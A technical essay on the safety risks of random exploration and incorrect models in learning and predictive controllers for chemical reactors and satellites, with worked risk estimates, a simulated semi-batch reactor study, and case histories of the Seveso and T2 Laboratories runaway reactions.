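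Engineers classify noise by colour: white noise is independent at every step, pink noise has more slow variation, and red noise has more still. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone, as an untrained policy would, for 100 runs of 50 steps with each colour. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. Command sizes had the same distribution in all three cases, so checking the size of each command would not have revealed the difference. López and Cruz warn that slower noise can drive the robot into the boundaries of its workspace.

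For reactors and satellites, this warning matters more than the usual advice about which noise to choose. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that pink noise outperformed white noise on a wide range of tasks and recommended it as the default. López and Cruz prefer noise that fades towards red, because in their tests the robot learned about as efficiently with red noise as with pink and moved less jerkily. Neither recommendation accounts for how close the system comes to a state from which it cannot recover. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) suggests that white noise suits small spaces and red noise larger ones, which would mean that a system with a small recoverable set needs fast-changing noise.

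In training for InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues drew a new state-dependent noise function only once every 2,000 steps or more. At one command a second, that is over half an hour between draws. If a function happens to add torque in the direction the satellite is already rotating, it keeps doing so until the next draw. This is harmless in a simulator, but in orbit it could be worse than independent random torques of the same size.

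### How many commands random exploration needs

Undirected exploration also increases the exposure $N$, because it can take far more steps than directed exploration to find a good policy. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a chain of states, like a combination lock, where the only reward is at the end. In each state, one command leads to the next state and every other command leads back to the start.

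With 20 states and two commands in each, a random explorer must make 20 correct choices in a row, which has a chance of $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million, per attempt. Since most attempts fail early, reaching the reward takes about 2.1 million commands on average, which is 24 days at the satellite's rate and 20 months at the reactor's. An explorer that remembers which commands it has tried needs at most 230: 210 to try each wrong command once, including the steps back to the next untried one, and 20 for the final pass. If $p$ is one in a million, the random explorer has about a 68% chance of at least one unsafe event before it first reaches the reward, allowing for the wide variation in search length. The chance for the explorer with a memory is about 0.02%.

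Whitehead (1991) proved a more general lower bound for tasks that give a reward only at the goal. Until it first finds the goal, a learner without prior knowledge wanders at random. If random commands lead away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. For example, if 55% of the commands that change the distance increase it, each extra step of distance multiplies the time by about 55/45, so 20 extra steps multiply it by about 55. If the two directions are equally likely, the time grows only linearly. According to Thrun and Moller, Thrun showed in 1992 that rules that prefer rarely tried or poorly predicted commands avoid exponential learning times in several kinds of deterministic problem.

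The exponential bound depends on how the engineer sets up the learning. Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Exploration with and without a Map* that if the learner loses one point for every command, the same basic algorithm reaches the goal in a number of steps that grows at most with the cube of the number of states. The learner then rates commands it has already tried below untried ones, so it searches systematically. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* proves that changing the initial values also removes the exponential growth.

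This remedy assumes an ergodic environment, so systematic search is still dangerous when a mistake is permanent. In the chain that *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses, a wrong command ends the episode. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) proves its lower bound with a similar chain, where a wrong command leads to a bad branch that the system cannot leave. A simulator can start another episode after a failure, but if each failed episode were a lost satellite, random exploration of the 20-state chain would lose about a million satellites. The explorer with a memory would lose up to 20, which is still far too many.

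Reactors and satellites are usually easier to learn to control than these chains because their rewards also indicate whether the controller is getting closer to its target. The training lengths of the reactor policy (50,000 steps) and the satellite policy (500 million steps) are therefore better guides for estimating exposure than the exponential bounds.

### Limits on expected cost

Penalizing a learner for entering dangerous states changes its final policy, as it did for the simulated reactor in PC-Gym, but choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. If running close to the safety limit earns 1 extra point per run and a violation loses 1,000, the best policy will still run close to the limit whenever doing so adds less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation.

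Constrained Markov decision processes replace this guess with an explicit limit. Each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and the learner looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^{\,t} c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted cost and $\gamma_c$ discounts later costs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this one of the most popular formulations and names constrained policy optimization (CPO) among the well-known algorithms that use it.

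The limit applies to an average, so if a toxic release counts as 1 and $d$ is 0.1, a policy that causes an immediate release in one run out of ten satisfies the constraint. Discounting weakens the constraint further, because with $\gamma_c=0.99$ a release after 500 steps counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) adds that the average is also taken over starting states, so a policy may be safe from most of them and unsafe from a few. For example, a reactor policy could meet its limit over a year and still fail on the hottest days. In their survey of process engineering, Bloor and colleagues consider constraints in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

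*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends limits on total cost for quantities such as energy use, and calls limits at every step "indispensable in accident and damage avoidance". But its per-step limit also applies to expected cost. If an accident has a cost of 1 and the limit is one in a million per step, the constraint still permits the 500 expected accidents from the exposure calculation.

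An expected-cost limit can give real protection if the engineer sets it up differently. Suppose the cost is 1 for an irreversible event and 0 otherwise, summed without discounting over the whole service life. Then $d$ is an upper limit on the probability that such an event ever happens, and $d=0.001$ would be a meaningful safety target. Learning to meet this target is difficult because a learner without a model can estimate such a rare cost only from many thousands of runs, some of which end in the accident.

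Most constrained methods also don't ensure safety during training. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes safety during training from safety after deployment, and by default means the latter. It notes that safety during training is harder to achieve and has a smaller literature. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a stricter constraint that must hold at every step, including during training. Yang and colleagues likewise require every intermediate policy to be safe. They argue that this is almost impossible without some prior model, because the controller could then discover unsafe commands only by trying them.

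### Exploration on real equipment

One objection is that nobody sends random commands to a live reactor or satellite, and satellite projects have mostly avoided doing so. The InnoCube satellite's controller learned in a simulator, and Djebko and colleagues report that earlier AI-based attitude control had been tested only in simulators and laboratories. An earlier project on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite aimed for a test in orbit, but its full AI control loop ran only in simulation and on the ground.

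Researchers have tried random exploration on real robots, and in at least one case it damaged the hardware. Raffin and colleagues sent independent random commands to a robot neck moved by four tendons. They limited each change in tendon force to 5 N and kept the forces between 10 and 40 N, while a separate controller monitored the motor current 3,000 times a second. They still had to stop the experiment early because the rapidly changing commands were wearing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. With smoother noise, the same robot learned in two hours of training to reach its target positions to within about 3 mm.

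The tendons were wearing out even though every command was within its limits. An engineer should therefore include wear in the list of irreversible outcomes and count movements as well as violations. A reactor's coolant valve that receives a new random setting every 25 seconds moves 3,456 times a day. Noise that changes more slowly causes less wear but, as the calculations above show, makes the system more likely to leave the recoverable set.

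No one has established whether random exploration has ever caused a toxic release or the loss of a satellite. The accidents at Paterson and Dalton and the losses of Lewis and Lunar Trailblazer had other causes. Even if it never has, that would be weak evidence that it is safe, because so few controllers have explored on chemical plants or satellites.

Random commands can also reach a live plant after a policy has trained in a simulator. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method for batch reactors, in which a policy first trains on an approximate model and then continues to learn online to adapt to the true plant. If the policy explores randomly on a live plant in the second stage, the engineer should estimate the risk as for any other exploration, with $N$ as the number of online steps.

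Noise can remain after learning has stopped, because many algorithms train a policy that includes random deviations. López and Cruz switched the randomness off when they measured how well their policies performed, and an engineer should check that the deployed software does the same. If the noise stays on, a reactor controller makes about 1.3 million random draws a year. With a standard deviation of 2.5 K and no cap, the largest would typically set the coolant about 12 K too warm.

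## Estimating what an incorrect model does inside model predictive control

MPC can cause an accident even without exploration. Each plan depends on the prediction model $f$, the constraint function $g$ and the estimated state $\hat{x}$, and an error in any of them can make the optimiser treat a dangerous plan as safe.

### Why optimisation leads to the limits

A plant usually earns most when it runs at one of its limits. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, calls a constraint active if the best economic operation holds it at its limit, and regards controlling active constraints as usually the most important part of running a plant profitably. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, prove a version of this for a semi-batch reactor, a vessel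 that receives a reactant gradually. Under their assumptions, the fastest batch never spends time cooling the vessel while it is below its temperature limit. When cooling capacity limits the batch, the best feed rate uses all of that capacity.

*MPC*, a review of industrial practice by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, describes how controllers use the model's gains to choose a steady operating point, often with a linear program. The best solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the permitted region, where several constraints meet.

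At such a point there is no room for error. If the optimiser plans for a temperature of exactly $T_{\max}$, the plant reaches

$$T = T_{\max} + e$$

where $e$ is the plant's temperature minus the predicted one. Every positive $e$ is a violation. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the plant breaks its limit half the time. Had the best operating point been 5 K inside the limit, only errors above 5 K would have mattered. A negative $e$ mostly costs production.

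Optimisation also tends to select plans that the model gets wrong. Suppose that ten feeding plans would each overheat the reactor, and each has an independent 10% chance of looking safe because of a model error. If the model predicts a shorter batch for all ten than for any safe plan, the optimiser chooses a dangerous one with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

### Errors that feedback corrects and errors that it amplifies

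Many industrial MPC controllers measure the state again at every step and also correct their predictions. The simplest correction method, which Darby and colleagues describe as still widely used, adds the current difference between measurement and prediction to all later predictions.

This method copes well with a moderately wrong gain. Suppose that one unit of command eventually changes the temperature by $G$, that the model has $\hat{G}$ instead, and that the temperature settles between corrections. If the temperature is $e$ degrees from the limit, the controller changes the command by $e/\hat{G}$, and the temperature moves by $eG/\hat{G}$. The remaining distance is

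$$e_{\text{new}} = \left(1-\frac{G}{\hat{G}}\right)e$$

The following table starts with a reactor 4 K below its limit.

| Plant gain ÷ model gain | After one correction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 K below | 0.2 K below | 0.03 K below |
| 1.5 | 2 K above | 1 K below | 0.5 K above |
| 2.5 | 6 K above | 9 K below | 13.5 K above |

Feedback corrects the error as long as the plant responds less than twice as strongly as the model predicts, but the first correction may already break the limit. Beyond a factor of two, feedback amplifies the error.

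Smaller corrections widen this range. If the controller makes only a fraction $\lambda$ of the calculated change, the factor becomes $1-\lambda G/\hat{G}$, and the error shrinks for any positive ratio of gains if $\lambda$ is small enough. In a related result for linear MPC, Heath and Wills proved that a strong enough penalty on the commands guarantees stability if the plant is stable by itself and a zero command is permitted. If the controller also removes steady offsets, the guarantee requires a further condition on the model's steady-state error. The result does not cover a reactor near its unstable upper crossing.

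A wrong sign is worse, because the factor is then greater than one for every choice of $\lambda$ and each correction pushes the system further the wrong way. With a ratio of −0.5, a reactor 1 K above its limit would go to 1.5 K, 2.25 K and 3.4 K above it. In Control Global's *Model Predictive Control*, a practitioner recalls that some plant-wide models had the wrong sign for variables far downstream, where the effect of a command had almost disappeared. A sign can also be right at first and wrong later, for example if a semi-batch reactor's model leaves out the unreacted material that builds up under stronger cooling.

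When the model omits a delay in the plant, the controller repeats corrections whose effect has not yet appeared. With the right gain but one step of unmodelled delay, the same reactor swings from 4 K below its limit to 4 K above it and back every six steps, indefinitely. With two steps of unmodelled delay, the swings grow by about 15% per step. Slower corrections avoid these swings but leave a disturbance uncorrected for longer. *Sensitivity integrals and related inequalities for process control systems* (2019) examines an unstable reactor under a simpler, non-predictive controller. Errors of 10% in the gain, time constant and delay raised the control loop's maximum amplification of disturbances.

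A missing reaction is harder to correct because its effect changes with the state. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) uses a standard test of this kind, the Williams-Otto reactor, in which the plant forms an intermediate substance that the model omits. Both constraints are active at the plant's most profitable state, so prediction errors there can lead to violations. Adding a constant to the predictions makes them right at the present state but leaves their slopes wrong, and Shead, Rossiter and Muske note that such corrections can therefore fail when a constraint is active. For example, if an unmodelled reaction releases 10 kW at 350 K and twice as much for every 10 K of heating, a correction fitted at 350 K accounts for only 10 kW of the 40 kW released at 370 K.

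Feedback can make a wrong state estimate harmful even when the model is perfect. If a gyroscope that InnoCube relies on for its attitude read 0.01° per second too high, a controller that kept the estimated attitude on target would turn the real satellite by 6° in ten minutes, and the measurements would agree with the predictions throughout. In a reactor, the estimated amount of unreacted material is a common source of error, because plants usually have to infer it from other measurements.

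The constraint may also be wrong. *Safe Exploration and Escape Local Minima with Model Predictive Control* (Soloperto, Mesbah and Allgöwer, 2022) points out that MPC depends on an accurate constraint set as well as an accurate model. If a decomposition starts at 365 K and the controller's limit is 370 K, good feedback will hold the vessel at 370 K, and more accurate control will only make the violation more certain.

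*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) warns that a wrong model, a wrong constraint or an outside disturbance can also leave the optimiser with no feasible solution, and the controller then has no command to send. This is most likely when the system is near or past a limit, which is when the right command matters most.

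Finally, feedback cannot correct an error by increasing a command that is already at its maximum. Darby and colleagues add that a fully open or closed valve creates new model errors, because every variable that depends on that valve stops responding as the model predicts. In both examples below, the controller has no spare cooling or braking.

### A reactor with less cooling than its model

The parameters for this example come from Zhou and Matias's simulated polymerization reactor. The model has a heat of reaction of 327,240 J/mol, and its cooling removes 21,496 W for each degree of difference between reactor and coolant. Assume that the coolant is 40 K colder than the reactor and can get no colder, and that the material reacts as fast as it enters. (In one of their simulated batches the difference was 43 K after two hours, so 40 K is realistic.) An optimiser that wants the shortest batch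 feeds as much as the modelled cooling can handle:

$$F=\frac{21{,}496\times 40}{327{,}240}\approx 2.63\ \text{mol/s}$$

If the real reaction releases 20% more heat than the model predicts and the real cooling removes 20% less, then at 2.63 mol/s the plant releases about 1,032 kW but removes only 688 kW, a surplus of 344 kW. The two errors multiply, so the plant releases $1.2/0.8=1.5$ times the heat it can remove. The highest feed rate it could sustain is 1.75 mol/s. If both errors had the opposite sign, the plant would use only two thirds of its cooling and the batch would take longer than necessary.

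The vessel holds the equivalent of about 4,000 kg of water, so the surplus heats it by 1.2 K per minute at first. If the temperature starts at its target, it would leave a band of ±0.7 K after about 34 seconds. With a constant feed, it would level off 20 K too high, where the larger temperature difference from the coolant makes up for the weak cooling. This estimate assumes that the feed alone sets the reaction rate. If unreacted material has accumulated or a second reaction starts, the heating can accelerate instead.

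An MPC controller would reduce the feed when it measured the rise, but without a correction to its predictions it would not reduce it enough. Suppose that every new plan aims to bring the temperature back to the limit within five minutes. When the vessel is $x$ degrees too hot, the controller chooses the feed rate from

$$327{,}240\,F = 21{,}496\,(40+x)-\frac{C\,x}{300}$$

where $C$ is the heat capacity of the contents, 16.8 MJ/K. The last term is the extra cooling power needed to remove the excess heat in 300 seconds. In the real plant this rule settles at $x\approx 5.9$ K. Every plan predicts that the reactor is about to cool, and it never does. A more aggressive controller would settle closer to the limit, while one that allowed 30 minutes for the correction would scarcely control the temperature at all.

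Industrial controllers add the gap between measured and predicted output to their later predictions, which can remove such a steady offset. Kuntz (2024) gave the first general proof of stability for nonlinear controllers of this kind, under conditions that include keeping the steady state slightly inside its constraints. The proof concerns where the system ends up, so it does not rule out damage to a reactor on the way there.

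### The semi-batch study

Zhou and Matias tested the same 20% errors in a much more detailed simulation. Their reactor turns a gas into a polymer at 351 K, with a tolerance of 0.7 K, until it has received 3,250 kg of the gas. A safety trip ends the simulation if the temperature reaches 373.15 K.

Two of the three controllers compared used nonlinear MPC, meaning MPC whose model includes the curved response of the reaction rate to temperature. Both updated their plan every 30 seconds, predicted 30 minutes ahead and used a simplified model with twelve state variables. One used the nominal values for heat of reaction and cooling throughout. The other estimated both quantities every second from the measured reactor temperature, jacket temperature and pressure. The third controller used conventional feedback without a prediction model. It lowered the feed of initiator (the substance that starts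 the reaction) or the gas pressure when the temperature controller's cooling demand exceeded the cooling available.

Each controller ran five batches with different measurement noise in each of four simulated plants, 60 runs in all. The hardest plant also had a gel effect, in which the reaction speeds up as the mixture thickens because growing polymer chains meet less often and fewer of them stop growing. Neither MPC version's model included this effect. The table shows how many of the five batches finished within every limit.

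| Simulated plant | MPC with fixed parameters | MPC with estimated parameters | Feedback without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal heat and cooling | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% less heat, 20% more cooling | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% more heat, 20% less cooling | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, with the gel effect | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the last two plants, all ten batches under fixed-parameter MPC reached the safety trip, after about 50 minutes on average. In the plant with less heat and more cooling, the other four batches finished but were at times too cold. The peak temperatures of the failed runs, about 373.4 K, do not show how hot the vessel would have become, because the simulation ended there.

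In a separate check, predictions 30 seconds ahead were typically wrong by 0.26 K with the fixed parameters and by 0.02 K with the estimated ones. An operator could easily overlook an error of 0.26 K. The estimator's values for heat and cooling were within 0.1% of the true ones.

In preliminary runs, Zhou and Matias tuned the fixed-parameter controller to penalize temperature errors ten times as heavily, but it still tripped in both adverse plants. This agrees with the industrial experience of Darby and colleagues, who write that one "cannot simply tune an MPC controller to compensate for a poor model."

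A fallback did not prevent the failures either. In the ten failed batches, the program could not find an acceptable plan at 133 of 985 updates. Each time, it stopped both feeds and requested full cooling, but stopping the feeds does not remove the material already in the vessel. About 136 updates, including some of those 133, took longer than 30 seconds to compute. The simulation ignored this delay, but a real plant would have received those commands late.

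The study makes the fixed-parameter controller look worse than typical industrial MPC, partly because this controller, unlike many industrial ones, did not correct for a persistent gap between prediction and measurement. The five batches per plant differed only in their noise, so five trips are closer to one repeated result than to five independent tests. The estimating version had an advantage because it adjusted exactly the two parameters that the researchers had changed. However, it also handled the gel effect, which it did not model, apparently by adjusting those parameters to account for the extra heat.

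The controller without a model shows that the adverse plants were controllable. Its batches took only about 1% longer than those of the estimating MPC. But it too depended on its settings. In a further test with the gel effect, raising one gain from 8 to 10 led to a trip. With three times the measurement noise and actuators half as fast, both successful controllers let the temperature rise slightly above the limit in the plant with more heat and less cooling.

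### A satellite that brakes too late

Suppose a satellite has to turn by 60° as fast as possible. The optimal plan is to accelerate at full torque for the first 30° and brake at full torque for the last 30°. InnoCube's long-axis wheel allows an acceleration of 3.3° per second every second, so the turn takes about 8.5 seconds and reaches a peak of 14° per second. These figures ignore the one-second interval between commands.

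If the real braking is 20% weaker than the model predicts, the satellite needs $30/0.8=37.5^\circ$ to stop, so it overshoots by 7.5°. After the first second of braking, the controller measures that the satellite is turning faster than predicted and calculates that it needs more torque, but the wheel is already at its maximum. If the original plan had used only 80% of the maximum torque, the controller could have made up nearly all of the difference.

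The example assumes that the satellite's acceleration matches the model. If the torque were 20% weaker in both directions, the satellite would also gain less speed, and a fixed schedule that switched to braking at 30° would stop it exactly on target because the two errors would cancel. MPC would instead measure the lower speed, calculate that braking could wait until 33.3°, and overshoot by 6.7°.

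Whether an overshoot matters depends on what lies beyond the target. Suppose the satellite carries the Sun-sensitive camera from the earlier example, with a view that extends 3° from its axis, and the Sun is 5° beyond the target. The planned turn keeps the Sun 2° outside the camera's view. If the satellite overshoots by 7.5°, the camera turns 2.5° past the Sun before turning back, and sunlight enters it for about four seconds.

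One second after braking begins, even the incorrect model predicts a stop 2.5° past the target, where the Sun would be in view. If the controller treats the Sun limit as absolute, no sequence of commands satisfies it, and the optimiser returns no plan. An engineer therefore has to decide in advance what the satellite does then. Full braking is still the best command here, although it can no longer save the camera.

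The satellite left the recoverable set before it began to brake. Given its actual braking, it had to start braking by 27.6° into the turn to keep the Sun out of view. Up to that point it had only accelerated, and every measurement had matched its prediction.

### Comparing the two risks

Random commands cause harm by chance, and the risk normally ends when learning ends. A model error, by contrast, affects every plan for as long as the controller uses the model, so repeating a batch under the same conditions leads to much the same result.

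An engineer should therefore calculate the risk from an incorrect model differently from the risk of random exploration. If each batch of random exploration has an independent 1% risk of a runaway, the chance of at least one runaway in 100 batches is 63%. If instead there is a 1% chance that the model overestimates the cooling enough to cause a runaway, the chance over 100 batches in the same conditions is still about 1%, but when the model is that wrong, the first batch is likely to fail. Controllers that use the same model also share its errors, so ten satellites could all be lost on the same manoeuvre, whereas independent random commands would rarely destroy all ten.

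A long record of random commands without accidents puts an upper bound on the chance of an accident per command. A few successful batches with a model are strong evidence that it is good enough in those conditions, but almost no evidence about other conditions. In the satellite example, the overshoot is always an eighth of the turn. Turns of 16° would overshoot by 2° and stay just outside the Sun limit, so the error might go unnoticed for months, but the first 60° turn towards the Sun would overshoot by 7.5° and destroy the camera.

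Conditions can also change without any new command. Deposits on a vessel's wall gradually weaken the cooling, as does warmer river water in summer. Faults can change conditions suddenly. *Contingency Detection Integrated Model Predictive Control for Resilient Load Frequency Control* (2026) shows for a power grid that, if the controller does not detect a fault that changes how the system responds, its predictions can be wrong even with no outside disturbance. A stopped stirrer in a reactor or a failed wheel on a satellite would be such a fault.

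Theoretical guarantees have a similar gap. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) studies models whose error must stay within a limit that depends on the state and the command. It cites results showing that, for certain kinds of plant, a model learned from data can come as close as desired to meeting such a limit, but only in regions with enough data. Plants seldom have much data on states near a runaway because operators try to avoid them.

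Avoiding exploration can increase the risk from an incorrect model, because the controller may never collect the data that would expose the error. *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) combines exploration with MPC. At the start of each trial, the controller draws one model at random from those that fit the data so far and plans as if it were correct. Its behavior varies a lot in early trials, when many models still fit, and varies less as the data rule models out. Under certain conditions, the paper bounds the expected number of trials that violate a constraint. A bound of two or three trials may be acceptable when a violation means a spoiled batch, but not when it means a toxic release or the loss of a satellite.

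## Checking a model before relying on it: Seveso, T2 Laboratories and Hitomi

The toxic release at Seveso in 1976, the explosion at T2 Laboratories in 2007 and the loss of the satellite Hitomi in 2016 show what can happen when commands rest on a wrong belief about a system. People and conventional software chose the commands, and no learning controller was involved. The accidents are therefore not evidence about MPC as such, but an MPC controller with the same error in its model would have planned on the same basis. A test that was already available would have exposed the error beforehand at T2 and on Hitomi, though this is less certain for Seveso.

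### Seveso: heating below the expected temperature

The ICMESA factory near Milan made batches of trichlorophenol, a chemical used to produce disinfectants. Early on Saturday 10 July 1976, the operators stopped a batch partway through because the plant was closing for the weekend. They shut off the steam heating and the stirrer and went home, leaving the mixture at about 158°C. About seven hours later, a runaway reaction burst the reactor's safety disc, and the contents blew out through a vent in the roof for about 20 minutes.

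The cloud contained dioxin, a highly toxic by-product that forms mainly at high temperatures. Gustin (2001), in *How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents*, puts the amount at about 2 kg. Hailwood (2016), in *Seveso*, reports that the dioxin contaminated about 1,800 hectares and that the authorities eventually evacuated 736 people. HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976* attributes no human deaths to the dioxin, but many people fell ill and thousands of animals died.

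*Leakage of toxic substances at a chemical plant*, by Kobayashi and Tamura, reports that before the accident people thought a runaway could begin only above 230°C, so a mixture at 158°C seemed to have a safety margin of 72°C. Experiments after the accident showed that the mixture could start heating itself at 180°C, which reduces the margin to 22°C. The operating instructions required operators to cool the batch to 50 or 60°C before leaving it, but didn't explain why. Kobayashi and Tamura suggest that this may be why the operators ignored the instructions.

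The chemist Paolo Cardillo collected the later measurements. The following table, based on his *ICMESA di Seveso, la cronaca e le cause dell’incidente*, shows how much the apparent starting temperature depended on the test. Givaudan owned the plant.

| Test of the reaction mixture | Temperature at which heating appeared |
|---|---|
| Instrument dating from 1970 | 230°C |
| Givaudan, sample warmed by 2.5°C per minute | 200°C |
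| Givaudan, sample warmed by 0.5°C per minute | 185°C |
| Later, more sensitive instruments | 180°C (a weak reaction, previously unknown) |

A reaction like this has no sharp starting temperature. It slows steeply as the mixture gets colder but never quite stops, so the "onset" is only the temperature at which a particular instrument first detects the heat. Givaudan's parent company, Hoffmann-La Roche, found that the mixture at 160°C heated itself by about 2°C in a day when no heat could escape. The faster of Givaudan's two scans warmed a small sample 1,800 times as quickly, which made such slow self-heating easy to miss. In a reactor holding several tonnes, little of the heat escapes, so it builds up.

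Givaudan estimated that, without heat loss, the mixture would take five to ten days to warm by 20°C if it started at 160°C, but only seven or eight hours if it started at 185 to 190°C. The midpoints of these ranges imply that heating becomes 24 times faster over 27.5°C, doubling in speed about every 6°C. A 30°C error in the mixture's temperature would therefore put an engineer's estimate of the time available off by a factor of about 32.

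These figures also don't explain why the mixture ran away so quickly, since at 158°C it should have taken days. Hailwood describes an explanation Theofanous published in 1981. The reactor was only about a third full, and steam had heated its upper wall to about 300°C. Once the stirrer stopped, heat radiating from the wall could have warmed a thin layer at the surface to 220 or 230°C, enough to start the reaction there. Gustin thinks no overheating was necessary. In his account, the decomposition produces substances that speed it up, so it can begin unnoticeably at 160 or 170°C and accelerate after a delay. Samples held at a constant 190°C did start to heat after a long wait, although temperature scans of similar mixtures showed nothing below 230°C.

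The dispute is hard to settle because, as Gustin notes, published accounts differ even on the reactor's temperature when the operators left it. If Theofanous is right, a prediction model would have been wrong to assume that the whole vessel was at one temperature. If Gustin is right, it would have been wrong to assume that a mixture that is stable for an hour is stable for a weekend. Neither assumption would have caused visible errors in a normal batch, because the operators stirred it throughout and cooled it promptly at the end.

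The safety equipment was not designed for a runaway reaction either. According to HSE, the company had chosen the disc's bursting pressure to guard against excess pressure in the compressed air used to transfer materials. A disc that burst at a lower pressure would have vented the reactor at a lower, less hazardous temperature. The plant also had no equipment to catch the vented material.

Some of the missing knowledge had already been published. Kobayashi and Tamura count five similar accidents before 1976. In an account that Cardillo quotes, J. Sambeth writes that nobody searched the literature while developing the process, so the management did not know about these accidents.

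### T2 Laboratories: a reaction just above the tested range

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a fuel additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

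The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident. Its report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), concludes that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the runaway hazard. One of the owners, a chemist, had developed the process in about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass vessel. The owner never saw extreme heating in these tests, but never took the mixture above 193°C.

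The CSB had a laboratory repeat the process in small sealed cells. The intended reaction gave off heat at about 177°C, as expected. Above 199°C, a second, much stronger reaction began. It raised the temperature by 1,300°C per minute and burst the cells. The owner's tests had stopped about 6°C below the temperature at which this second reaction began.

In the plant, the operator normally started the cooling at about 182°C, 17°C below the temperature at which the second reaction began. When the cooling failed, the intended reaction released enough heat to start the second one. A controller that measured the temperature every 25 seconds, like the one in the example reactor, might not have taken any measurements between the start of the second reaction and the explosion.

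The glass vessel had also been a misleading guide to how much cooling the plant's reactor would need. It sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling because, as at Dalton, the small vessel had far more surface per litre through which to lose heat. If it had the same shape as the plant's reactor, it had about 21 times as much.

Three of T2's first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and the reaction in one of them ran out of control. Each time, T2 changed the recipe instead of repeating the batch to find the cause, and it announced a successful start-up after the eleventh batch. At batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and there is no record that it analyzed how this affected the heat balance.

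T2 then completed 133 of the larger batches before the explosion. By the rule used earlier for accident-free commands, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of an explosion was below about 2.3% per batch. At three batches a week, the record was compatible with an average of one explosion every 15 weeks. The bound also assumes that the cooling keeps working.

The cooling system had no backup. Water came from the city supply through one control valve, and the CSB listed several single faults that could have stopped it, including a stuck valve, a blocked pipe and mineral scale. T2 did no preventive maintenance on the system and ran its parts until they failed.

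T2 also based the reactor's relief system on its mistaken understanding of the reaction. It sized the rupture disc for the gas that a normal batch produces and had it set to burst at 400 psi (28 bar). CSB concluded that a disc of any size with that setting would probably not have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. In the test cells, the pressure rose by up to 32,000 psi per minute, a rate that would take it from the disc's 400 psi to the reactor's rated 600 psi in under half a second. A disc set at 75 psi would probably have opened during the intended reaction. The liquid would then have boiled off, taking heat and reactants with it, and the second reaction would not have started.

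A prediction model fitted to T2's laboratory data would have appeared accurate in every normal batch but omitted the second reaction. A controller's temperature limit should therefore never exceed the highest temperature at which someone has tested the mixture, however accurate the model is at lower temperatures.

### Calorimetry beyond the normal operating range

An engineer can look for such reactions with calorimetry, which measures the heat that a small sample gives off. The engineer deliberately explores the dangerous states, but with so little material that the worst outcome is a burst test cell in a protected laboratory.

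The test has to cover at least the temperatures that the plant could reach if all cooling failed. If the mixture is at $T_0$ when this happens, and the remaining reactant then reacts completely, the temperature rises to

$$T_{\text{end}} = T_0 + \frac{(-\Delta H_R)\,C_A}{\rho C_p}$$

where the last term is the limit on self-heating from the earlier discussion of depletion. The European Commission describes the typical accident in these terms: the cooling fails, the leftover reactants heat the mixture, and at the temperature they reach a decomposition begins that adds heat of its own.

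Gustin gives figures for such a case, the 1993 accident at Hoechst's Griesheim works in Frankfurt, which released about ten tonnes of reaction mixture. The normal temperature was 80°C, and the intended reaction could heat the mixture by about 100°C. A test therefore had to reach at least 180°C, far above the temperature of any successful batch. During the accident the temperature could have reached 160°C or more, and decomposition reactions began that released nearly three times as much heat per mole as the intended one. If another reaction occurs below $T_{\text{end}}$ during a test, the engineer has to add its heat to the sum and continue testing up to the new, higher $T_{\text{end}}$.

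The tests should extend other conditions besides temperature. The Seveso accident suggests holding some samples at a constant temperature for longer than the mixture could wait in the plant, including over a weekend or a strike. A scan at 2.5°C per minute goes from 160 to 230°C in 28 minutes, so it cannot reveal a reaction that takes hours to get going. The samples should also include mixtures from interrupted batches, since the Seveso batch had stopped at a stage where the instructions never allowed a shutdown. The apparatus must prevent heat from escaping or make up for the loss. Otherwise the test will have the same flaw as T2's, which used a glass vessel that lost heat.

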